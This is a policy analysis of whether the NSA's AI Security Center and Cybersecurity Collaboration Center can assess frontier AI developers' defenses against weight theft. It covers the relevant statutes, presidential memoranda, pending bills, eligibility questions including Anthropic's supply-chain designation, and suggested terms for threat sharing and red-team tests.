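# Can the NSA Assess the Security of Frontier AI Developers? The AI Security Center and the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

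## The two NSA centers and the difference between advice and assessment

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications and other electronic signals. It is also responsible for keeping foreign spies out of the computer systems that the US military and intelligence services depend on. Since 2020, its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has worked with private companies on cyber defense. That center includes a smaller unit for artificial intelligence, the AI Security Center, which NSA's director announced in 2023.

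A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether these frontier developers' defenses would stop a determined foreign government. The NSA is an obvious candidate to judge this, because its staff watch how such governments break into networks. So far, though, its two centers mostly publish advice and pass on warnings, which is different work from examining a company's defenses and judging how well they would hold up.

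### Two jobs in one agency

NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* places both of the agency's jobs under cryptology, so the people who intercept other countries' messages work in the same organization as the people who make the codes for American weapons. NSA describes its defensive job as removing threats to national security systems, with a focus on the defense industrial base. The terms "national security systems" and "defense industrial base" have fairly exact meanings, which affect what NSA can do at an AI company.

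*National security system*, a glossary entry from NIST, the government's standards institute, gives the legal definition of the term. A federal agency must use or operate the system, or a contractor or other organization must operate it on an agency's behalf. The system must also be used for intelligence, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon, be critical to a military or intelligence mission, or permanently hold classified information. Routine payroll and personnel systems do not count as mission-critical. The computers on which a frontier developer trains its commercial models fall outside this definition, however valuable the models are, unless the developer runs those computers for the government.

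The defense industrial base is the set of companies that supply the Defense Department, including subcontractors. A frontier developer can join it by taking defense work. NSA offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a contract with the department or access to the department's non-public information.

NSA set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in December 2020, in a business park outside its own fence, to deal with such companies directly. The reason was partly legal. Tech Newsday's *U.S. National Security Agency Unveils Cybersecurity Center* (2021) reported that US officials complained that federal spy agencies are not allowed to collect data on domestic networks, and that foreign hackers know this and plan around it. Companies can see what happens on their own networks. "We only see part of the picture," Morgan Adamski, the center's chief, said in an NSA anniversary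 article (2021).

Adamski described how the exchange works in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*, an interview from a little over three years after the opening. NSA staff first pick the partners who could do the most with a piece of intelligence, based on their skills, information and customers. They cut the intelligence down to what a company can act on and lower its classification as far as they can. Then they send it through one of about 350 channels on Slack, Teams or whatever the partner already uses. Some channels reach a single company and others a whole sector. Adamski said this took minutes or hours, compared with weeks or months in the past.

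The center grew from fewer than ten partners to over 100 in its first year, and to about 850 by the time of the interview. Roughly 100 of those were large businesses such as internet and cloud providers. Adamski said she wanted more of the large ones because a big security company that receives a warning can protect all of its customers, and that the aim was not to protect one big company. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but a frontier developer needs nearly the opposite, because what needs protecting sits inside one company and a single successful theft may be enough to cause the harm.

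### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, who then led both NSA and US Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club on 28 September 2023. The center brought together NSA's existing work on AI security. Nakasone put the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because, as Breaking Defense reported, he considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility."

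An NSA study had prompted the decision, though accounts differ in emphasis. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), an Associated Press report, said the study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. In remarks quoted in Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), Nakasone started with the government's own use of AI. He said that defense contractors and owners of national security systems were buying and building more of it, and that adversaries would begin to look for weaknesses there. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reported Nakasone's view that NSA had "particular responsibilities" for this work as the federal manager for national security systems.

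The difference matters when a private company owns the model. Concern about AI in weapons and intelligence systems gives NSA a reason to examine the products the government uses, but the risk of model theft also gives it a reason to care about the security of a developer's servers, whether or not the government is a customer.

Nakasone promised that the center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property and help stop them (The Washington Times, 2023). *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) also quotes his warning that foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities. A year later, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, still named protecting intellectual property as one of the center's two main uses, in remarks published on the 315th Airlift Wing's website.

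The AI Security Center's daily work seems to have leaned toward the government's own AI. Axios' *NSA's new project takes aim at foreign AI hacks* (2023) predicted that much of it would concern how intelligence agencies and defense contractors could use AI safely, and noted that many of the threats had apparently not yet materialized. NSA's 2026 list of the Collaboration Center's offerings gives the AI center three tasks: finding vulnerabilities in AI, providing fixes, and publishing best practices for national security systems and the defense industrial base. The list does not include checking AI developers' defenses.

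NSA launched the Artificial Intelligence Security Center with the stated goal of defending the nation's AI through intelligence-driven work with industry, academia and other parts of government. The center's name may change under Executive Order 14434 of late September 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that, under Marine Corps guidance on the order, the new term covers the same technologies and leaves the rules on security and acquisition unchanged. The center's place inside NSA may also change in an agency-wide reorganization that ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are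 Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) described as due to begin in October.

### Why a state would want the weights

A trained AI model is stored in computer files as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, but the finished files can be copied to a storage device or over a network. The developer cannot recall a copy, and anyone who has one and suitable machines can run the model without the developer's account checks and monitoring. They can also train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

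There is good public evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA's civilian counterpart in cyber defense, named six such companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had drawn billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024 for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. They added that the Chinese government was likely aware of the practice and that it saved the companies time and money.

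The six companies used distillation, which imitates some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. They queried the models through commercial access, often using resellers and proxies. Stealing the weights would have given them the models themselves. The advisory is therefore evidence of motive, but it does not show how often anyone has tried to break in and steal the weights.

The defenses differ as well. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies asked developers to get better at spotting odd accounts and prompts, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share more intelligence with cloud providers and resellers. A developer could do all of this well and still keep its weights on a poorly guarded server.

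An intelligence agency can help a developer detect a break-in by sharing information that an ordinary security firm cannot sell. Suppose NSA learns from intercepted messages that a foreign service plans to use a certain rented server. The developer searches its records and finds that an employee's laptop has been connecting to that server for a week. Neither could have found the intruder alone. But the discovery provides little evidence about the developer's defenses in general, and the same search could miss a second intruder who uses a server unknown to NSA.

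### Five steps from advice to assessment

NSA could be involved with a developer at several levels, and people use phrases like "work with" and "help secure" for all of them. A five-step scale distinguishes the levels by how much NSA would know about the company's defenses, from least to most.

1. General guidance. NSA publishes advice that anyone may read, such as the paper on protecting AI training data that NSA and partner agencies released in May 2025. NSA learns nothing about the readers.
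2. Threat sharing. NSA gives a particular company intelligence about attackers, and the company may report what it sees in return. NSA learns what the company chooses to mention.
3. Technical help on request. The company brings a problem, such as a suspicious program on its network or a design for a new data center, and NSA specialists work on it. They get to know that corner of the company and perhaps no other.
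4. Testing within an agreed scope. Testers probe named systems, by agreed methods, for an agreed time. The result is a list of weaknesses in those systems. A clean result is no guide to the systems that the company left out.
5. Independent assessment with a finding. Examiners who do not answer to the developer gather evidence on everything that bears on the question, compare it with a stated standard, and conclude whether the developer meets it.

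Most of the centers' documented work with AI companies is general guidance and threat sharing. The Collaboration Center also offers defense contractors direct technical assistance and automated penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into a company's internal network. Those tests count as testing within an agreed scope.

Nakasone said the AI Security Center would contribute to "evaluation methodology," and The Washington Times described a hub for scrutinizing and testing AI. Both phrases sound ambitious, but in context they concern AI tools that national security agencies might adopt. Helping to write an evaluation method is also a much smaller role than going into a company and applying it.

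### What an assessment needs

NSA has experience reaching formal verdicts, but only about products. NSA says its NIAP program oversees the evaluation of commercial technology for use in national security systems. In 2021 the Collaboration Center certified 91 commercial components through the program and published 14 "protection profiles," which are vendor-neutral security requirements for products. The program has a recognized role, a product to examine, a written requirement, people able to test the product, and buyers who act on the certificate.

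An assessment of a developer needs the same five things, but each is harder to get. NSA needs authority, meaning a legal basis for the work and either the developer's consent or a duty on the developer to submit. It needs access to the relevant systems, records and employees, because otherwise it would only repeat the developer's own account. It needs a standard, set beforehand, for what sort of attacker the defenses should withstand, because a company that can keep out criminals may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. Its examiners must understand both how state hackers work and how AI developers store and run their models. Finally, the work must produce a finding that someone can rely on, whether that is the company's board, a government customer or an official with a decision to make. If any of these is missing, the work may still benefit the developer a lot, but as help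 or testing rather than as an assessment.

A security assessment also differs from a capability test, which measures what a model can do. To test a model's hacking ability, for example, examiners have it attack a practice network and count how often it breaks in. In a security assessment, they examine how a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. They check which employees and programs can read the weights, and may try, with permission, to smuggle out a decoy file of the same size. If any engineer could copy the weights, the capability test would not reveal it, though a high score would show how much a thief could gain from them.

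## What the law and presidential directives allow the centers to do

The AI Security Center's legal authority comes mainly from two short provisions that Congress passed in 2024 and 2025 and a presidential memorandum of June 2026. The verbs in these texts determine what the NSA director must do, what the director may do, and whether a company has to cooperate. Together, the texts give NSA a lot of room to help frontier developers, but they do not require developers to give the agency access.

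### The statute behind the AI Security Center

For its first fifteen months, the AI Security Center existed by decision of the NSA director. Congress put it into law in December 2024 with *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law on defense policy. Congress often attaches other bills to it, and section 6504 is part of the intelligence authorization act it attached that year.

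The NSA director had 90 days to establish the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Congress charged the new center with developing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence techniques," promoting secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and in the defense industrial base, and performing "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate."

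Congress defined counter-artificial intelligence as extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. Distillation fits this definition quite well, because the attacker learns about a model by querying it. Stealing an administrator's password and copying the model's weights fits less well, because the same method would work on any valuable file.

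The function of promoting secure adoption is aimed at organizations that use AI. It covers frontier developers with Pentagon contracts, but advice on adopting AI safely is of limited use to a company whose main problem is guarding the AI it makes. Most of the case for letting the center assess developers therefore depends on the third function, which has no specified audience or subject.

The Senate's draft, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), included two functions for the center that are not in the enacted text. The first on its list was a research test bed. NSA would have given academic and private researchers subsidized access to a secure environment for studying companies' proprietary models, with the vendors' consent. The center would also have coordinated with the AI Safety Institute at NIST, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's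 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The loss matters less for a security assessment than it seems to, because researchers using the test bed would have learned how the models behaved under attack but nothing about the servers where the vendors kept their own copies.

Section 6504 also bars the director from closing the center until three years after enactment. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2024, so the earliest closing date is 23 December 2027. The director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons at least six months before closing the center, which means by 23 June 2027 for a closure on the earliest date. If the director does nothing, the center continues.

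Congress also placed the AI Security Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center by statute. If the NSA reorganization planned for late 2026 moved it elsewhere, the director would have to reconcile the move with that statute. A change of name would not raise this problem.

### Guidance against theft by foreign states

Congress addressed theft more directly a year later in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The section became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the center the added function of developing guidance to defend AI technologies "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries," which includes copying model weights with a stolen password.

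To prepare the guidance, the director must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those that make it hard to protect from state theft or sabotage. The director must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a hostile state that gained access to them, and find strategies for detecting attacks, resisting them and recovering afterwards. Doing this well would be hard without learning how frontier developers work, and Congress allowed the director to collaborate with companies "on a voluntary basis" and to provide computing resources for the purpose.

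The director must publish the guidance, but Congress set no deadline. The director also decides which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it and whether to classify it. Giving a classified document to a handful of developers might therefore satisfy the duty to publish, and the public would have trouble telling whether the document existed.

Section 6601 resembles a more ambitious bill that Representative LaHood introduced in June 2025, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919; U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would have NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" through the AI Security Center. The playbook would cover vulnerabilities in AI data centers and "among advanced AI developers," whereas section 6601 covers only vulnerabilities in the technologies themselves. It would also address thieves that are not foreign states but have comparable resources. The bill's broad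 definition of theft includes insider theft, attacks through public interfaces, and the loss of important research ideas as well as weights.

H.R. 3919 would also require the director to report to the intelligence committees after 90 days and again after 270, with a public version of the final report. Section 6601 requires no report.

The bill comes closest to a security assessment in its instructions on working with industry. The director would have to engage with prominent developers, review their documents on risk and security, interview experts and visit facilities where companies develop AI. An NSA team visiting a developer's data center could learn things that published policies would not reveal. But the stated purpose of this engagement is to assess and anticipate what advanced AI systems can do, which is closer to a capability test than a security assessment. The bill also has no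 clause requiring developers to allow the visits.

The bill's disclaimer about regulation covers only the part of the playbook that identifies levels of security that would require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing AI. Under the disclaimer, that part neither authorizes nor requires regulatory or enforcement action. The other parts contain no enforcement power either. Section 6601 omits both the disclaimer and the passage it qualifies, so the absence of a disclaimer there does not imply a power to regulate.

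### From the 2024 memorandum to NSPM-11

President Trump rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, along with its associated guidance, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026. NSM-25 had told the AI Security Center to develop quick, classified tests of how far AI models could help with hacking. NSA can keep any skills it built while the memorandum was in force. The government continues to test models under Executive Order 14409, in a voluntary program in which NSA has a key role, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

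Most of NSPM-11 concerns how the military and the intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, but Section 4(c) concerns the companies that make it. The President gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA director is to act through the AI Security Center. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise describes the partnerships as something the memorandum "offers."

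The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint AI red-team exercises, help with vetting employees, joint security research that companies could not do alone, better physical and cyber security for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The words "may include" make the list optional even for the agencies, so a monthly threat briefing might satisfy the instruction. They also allow work that the list does not mention.

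Some items go well beyond advice. Protecting a data center, for instance, requires knowing about its doors, cables and guards. Vetting addresses the risk that an employee works for a foreign intelligence service, which the developer may not be able to discover from its own records.

The red-team item is less clear because NSPM-11 does not define the term. An AI red team can be a group that tests a model by trying to trick it into misbehaving, or one that imitates foreign spies and tries to steal the weights. The memorandum's definition of AI security covers everything from chips and servers to data and finished models, so both kinds of exercise would serve its purpose. Either way, the exercise is to be joint. If the developer helps choose the targets and write up the results, the testing is useful but does not produce an independent finding.

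Section 4(c) expands the range of companies that NSA can help. A developer with no ties to the Defense Department could receive support similar to that for defense contractors if it wanted it. The President made the whole memorandum subject to existing law and available funding.

NSPM-11 also gives NSA two tasks that sound more like assessment. NSA's director must work with the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to write baseline AI security practices for the "national security enterprise." The director must also help submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for "conformity verification," which means checking that a system meets its requirements. But the national security enterprise consists of government agencies, so the baseline applies to their AI and does not cover a developer's own network unless a contract brings it in.

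Contracts could in time put pressure on companies that want the government's business. The President told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly depart from the memorandum's policies, which include rigorous security testing of the AI that agencies adopt. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted that the memorandum's policy framework would probably turn into contract requirements. Those requirements would still not give NSA a general right to examine the companies.

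The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies had partnerships in place by then. The President did not require them to announce any, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that they missed the deadline. A classified annex, due in September, may contain further instructions.

NSA has dealings with the developers. In December 2026, it advised agencies that work with national security systems to strengthen their encryption after discoveries by frontier AI companies, as CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that publicly supported the move. The developers were providing knowledge about encryption to the government, so we can learn little from this case about partnerships to protect the developers themselves.

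### What the 2027 bills would add

Two sections of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the AI Security Center new work.

Section 701 would require NSA to set up a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence and threat information with AI companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the recipients as frontier AI developers, but the bill covers only those that provide AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A developer without such customers could not join, even if its weights were an attractive target for theft.

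The pilot would give NSA some reason to judge its partners' defenses. The director would set criteria for taking part, which could include a company's "cybersecurity and information security maturity" and its ability to protect classified information. If they did, NSA would have to judge both. The director would also set rules for handling the shared intelligence, with audit and compliance mechanisms. But a company could keep that intelligence at a separate site, so the audits might not reach the systems where it trains its models.

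The committee specified that taking part in the pilot would not count as government certification or endorsement of an AI system. The sharing arrangements could not establish "standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI. This limit applies only to arrangements under section 701, so the center could still issue guidance under section 6601. But an assessment against a stated standard would need a legal basis other than the pilot.

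Section 704 would bring back the research test bed from 2024. Researchers could use it to test proprietary models before release, again with the vendors' consent. NSA would then share guidance based on the tests to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against threats to the models and against their misuse by foreign actors. The committee also hopes the guidance will persuade leading vendors to take part.

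The committee seems to have reused an older text for the bill without fully updating it. The bill would insert the test bed as paragraph (3) of the center's functions and renumber the existing paragraph (3) as paragraph (4), but the list has had a paragraph (4), on "other functions," since section 6601 became law. The bill also refers the director to computing resources under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2024 version relied on the same order, and a 2025 Senate bill had a section with the same title as section 704.

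The House has its own version, H.R. 9624 (2026), which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said would "codify and expand the role" of the center. Section 6504 already codified the center, so only the expansion would be new, and the committee did not explain in its announcement what that would consist of.

These provisions are best treated as proposals as of December 2026. LegiScan's tracking page for S. 4615, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists the committee's written report of 5 August as the last step. The provisions may still become law inside another bill, as the last two intelligence authorization acts did. For example, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains that year's intelligence act as Division F. The House has passed its defense bill for 2027 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House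 Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate's text on the center could still change or drop out in negotiations, as it did in 2024.

| Instrument | Status | What NSA must or may do | Who is covered | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 505 of the 2024 Senate bill | Enacted without the test bed | Would have had to offer a research test bed | Researchers and model vendors | Yes, vendors must consent |
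| Section 6504 | Law since December 2024 | Must develop guidance and promote secure adoption; may take on other functions | Managers of national security systems and defense contractors for adoption; otherwise open | Yes, companies have no duties |
| Section 6601 | Law since December 2025 | Must develop and publish guidance; may collaborate | Agencies, researchers and companies that the director selects | Yes, collaboration is voluntary |
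| H.R. 3919 | Bill introduced in June 2025 | Would have to write a playbook, engage developers and visit facilities | Developers of AI that would gravely threaten national security if stolen | Yes, companies have no duties |
| October 2024 memorandum | Rescinded in June 2026 | Had to develop classified tests of hacking ability | AI models | No longer applies |
| NSPM-11, section 4(c) | In force since June 2026 | Must develop partnerships; may choose what they include | "Willing" private companies | Yes |
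| S. 4615, section 701 | Bill | Would have to run a threat-sharing pilot | AI suppliers to the Defense Department or intelligence agencies | Yes, they agree to join |
| S. 4615, section 704 | Bill | Would have to offer a test bed and share guidance | Researchers and model vendors | Yes, vendors must consent |

### Whether the center may assess a developer

On a broad reading, the center is already allowed to assess a developer that consents. Section 6504 lets the director add any function the director considers appropriate, which could include reviewing a developer's defenses. Section 6601 requires NSA to identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI and lets it work with companies to find them. In NSPM-11, the President told NSA to help secure the developers' technology and suggested hands-on ways to do so. NSA would not need the power to compel a developer that had consented, and these texts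 do not forbid its staff to write a judgment of the developer's security.

The catch-all can also be read more narrowly. NSA is to develop guidance, promote good practice, publish, collaborate and form partnerships. No provision requires it to assess a developer, gives it a right of entry or lets it order changes. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it. The functions listed before the catch-all are all advisory, so on that approach the director could add more advice but perhaps not formal verdicts on private companies. The 2024 Senate bill gives this reading some support, because it had the same catch-all but still listed the test bed separately.

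However, Congress may only have wanted to make the test bed compulsory. It also left the choice of other functions to the director's judgment, which makes it harder to argue that only advice qualifies. The broad reading is better on whether NSA may assess a developer by agreement, which it may. The narrow reading is right that NSA cannot make a developer agree and that nobody can hold the agency to a duty to assess.

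If a developer asked NSA to examine how it guards its model weights, the director could assign the job to the AI Security Center. If the company then closed a data center to the team, nothing in sections 6504 and 6601 or in NSPM-11 would let the team insist on access. If the team found that any engineer could copy the weights, NSA could explain the danger and recommend a fix, but the company could decline to make it.

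The two legal bases also differ in how long they are likely to last. President Trump ended the 2024 memorandum with one sentence in NSPM-11, and a later president could end NSPM-11 the same way. The statutory catch-all would remain until Congress changed it, but it depends on the director's judgment. A new director could therefore drop developer assessments without asking Congress, even before the law allows the center to close.

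## Getting a developer's agreement and fixing its scope

NSA needs a developer's help even to know where to look for a break-in. Bailey Bickley, who heads the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's work with defense contractors, told ClearanceJobs that the agency "rightly" lacks visibility into how foreign states target American companies' networks. NSA therefore has to ask the developer for the logs that could contain evidence of a break-in.

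Bickley also said that no contract or act of Congress obliges a company to work with the center. What NSA can learn about a developer therefore depends on the wording of an agreement. A company that lets NSA scan its public website or use one of its models has not agreed to let anyone examine the machines that store its weights.

### Which developers qualify for the contractor services

The quickest route to an agreement is through the free services that NSA already offers to companies with a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, the contract must be active but can be a subcontract, which NSA calls "a very low barrier for entry."

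Several frontier developers appear to be eligible. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract with the department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. By 1 May 2026, the department had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Google and xAI therefore have two grounds for eligibility. OpenAI qualifies through its 2025 contract for as long as that contract is active, and the $200 million ceiling does not show how long that will be.

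A developer without its own contract could still qualify as a subcontractor, for instance if a defense company builds a product on the developer's model. Selling subscriptions to a civilian agency would not be enough.

A company's eligibility doesn't settle which of its computers NSA may help protect. The Defense Department pays for the services largely to protect its own information on contractors' networks. A developer might keep that information in a separate government cloud and train its commercial models elsewhere. NSA also cites intellectual property theft as a reason for the services, so the training network could reasonably be included. But the developer and NSA should name the training network in the agreement, because otherwise the services might protect only the government cloud.

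### Anthropic's disputed standing

Anthropic is the hardest case. It had one of the 2025 contracts but refused to drop its limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in late February and early March 2026 President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. The order adds that the record offered to justify these actions "is slim."

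The government had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, the California court ruled for the company on the first designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it invalid under the statute and unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which allows the department to exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. The majority held that the department did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

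The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

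The surviving designation limits what the department buys. NSA's published eligibility rule does not mention such designations, so the ruling does not by itself stop NSA from helping Anthropic protect its weights. But the designation may have removed the company's grounds for eligibility. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article relaying Al Jazeera's reporting, says that Anthropic lost its military contracts because of the designation. Yet Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted in October that the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

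NSA's own dealings with Anthropic may supply the missing ground. The agency has exemptions that let it deal with the company and is using versions of its Mythos model experimentally, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta relayed. NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a contract with NSA for Mythos would presumably count as a defense contract. But the terms of the exemptions are not public, and the arrangement may not involve such a contract. A partnership under NSPM-11 would avoid the problem, since the memorandum only requires a company to be "willing."

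### What a company signs

Enrollment begins with a short web form, NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services Contact Form*, which has fields for the company's contract number, the part of the department it works for, and its supplier codes. NSA staff check that the company qualifies and offer a call. The company then signs what NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024) calls a "DIB Framework agreement," and commercial vendors help set up the services. A company can take one service or all of them. NSA says enrollment can take less than 30 minutes, although Bickley said a couple of days was more usual.

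That speed suits a small manufacturer that wants to block malicious websites, but a developer would need weeks and many lawyers to negotiate access to its most valuable files.

The information NSA and its vendors receive depends on the service. The web filter uses a company's domain queries, which are records of the internet addresses its computers try to reach. An early pilot examined more than 4 billion of them, according to the Sixteenth Air Force's *NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center releases first speaker series video*. The external scan lists the company's internet-facing machines and their flaws. The penetration test also identifies flaws inside the network, and a repeat test can show whether the company has fixed them. In threat sharing, the company decides what to send back.

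NSA signs a non-disclosure agreement with every partner. That addresses leaks to competitors or the press, but a promise not to disclose information does not limit how NSA itself uses it. NSA's service pages do not list the permitted uses, how long NSA may keep the data, or what happens to the data if a company leaves. Taking part is voluntary, so a company can presumably leave when it likes, but a developer would want the notice period and the deletion date in writing.

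The Defense Department runs a parallel information-sharing program for contractors through its Cyber Crime Center, DC3. An older version of that program's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, also provides for a voluntary "Framework Agreement," under which the two sides share information about protecting defense information on the contractor systems that hold it. NSA's agreement has a similar name but may not have the same terms. If it does, a training cluster that holds no defense information could fall outside it.

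A contractor that signs with NSA also keeps its other duties. Companies don't have to report incidents to NSA, but DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* explains that a standard defense contract clause requires some reports to DC3. If an NSA test found a real break-in, the developer might have to report it to DC3, another part of the department, regardless of the non-disclosure agreement.

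### Legal cover for sharing threat data

A developer that tells the government about an attack may reveal information about its customers, and a customer may sue. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It allows companies to share measures for stopping an attack and cyber threat indicators, such as a hacker's server address or a description of a software flaw, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

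The Act also limits how the government can use the information. Agencies may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they may make some use of it when writing rules on computer security. They may also use it for cyber defense and to prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

The Act's protections have two gaps for a developer dealing with NSA. A company that reports to the government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that sent the same report straight to NSA might lose that protection, though it would keep others. The Act also covers less material than an assessor would want. A stolen password or a server flaw fits the definition of an indicator fairly well, but a staff list or a recorded interview with an engineer does not.

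The law's future is also uncertain. Congress enacted it for ten years, to 30 September 2025, and has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that section 1706 of the House defense bill would extend it through 2035, and that 35 business associations had asked congressional leaders to keep that section. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

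If the law lapses again, information that companies have already shared will stay protected, but anything they share afterwards will not be. NSA could promise in the agreement to handle the data as if the law were still in force, but this would not stop a developer's customer from suing the developer. Keeping customers' data out of the exchange is therefore safer.

### An example with a rented cloud

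Suppose a developer trains its models on machines rented from a cloud provider. It agrees first to threat sharing, then to an external scan, then to a penetration test, and finally to a red-team attempt to steal its model weights. The terms below are suggestions, not NSA policy.

| Activity | Who must agree | Written limits | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat sharing | The developer; the cloud provider, if the logs belong to it; customers, if the records identify them | Server addresses, malicious files and times of attack; no prompts or customer names; a named NSA team | Customer data turns up in material the developer has sent |
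| External scan | The developer; the cloud provider, if its rules require approval | Listed addresses only, checked the same day; no attempt to break in; a cap on traffic | A service slows down, or an address belongs to someone else |
| Penetration test | The developer; the cloud provider, for any system it controls; customers whose data testers could open | Named accounts, dates and methods; invented customer records; no deleting or altering files | Testers see real customer data, disturb a training run or find a real intruder |
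| Red-team attempt on the weights | The developer's chief executive or board; the cloud provider; customers, as for the penetration test | A decoy file in place of the weights; no attacks on employees' homes or private accounts; a contact on each side who can halt the work | The team is able to copy the real weights, reaches another company's data or finds a real intruder |

The cloud provider's role grows with each successive activity. For threat sharing, NSA can send the developer a suspicious address and the developer can search its own logs, so the provider may not be involved. An external scan could hit the wrong machine, because cloud providers reassign addresses. If the developer gave one up the day before the scan, it may already belong to another customer, so someone should check the address list on the day of the scan.

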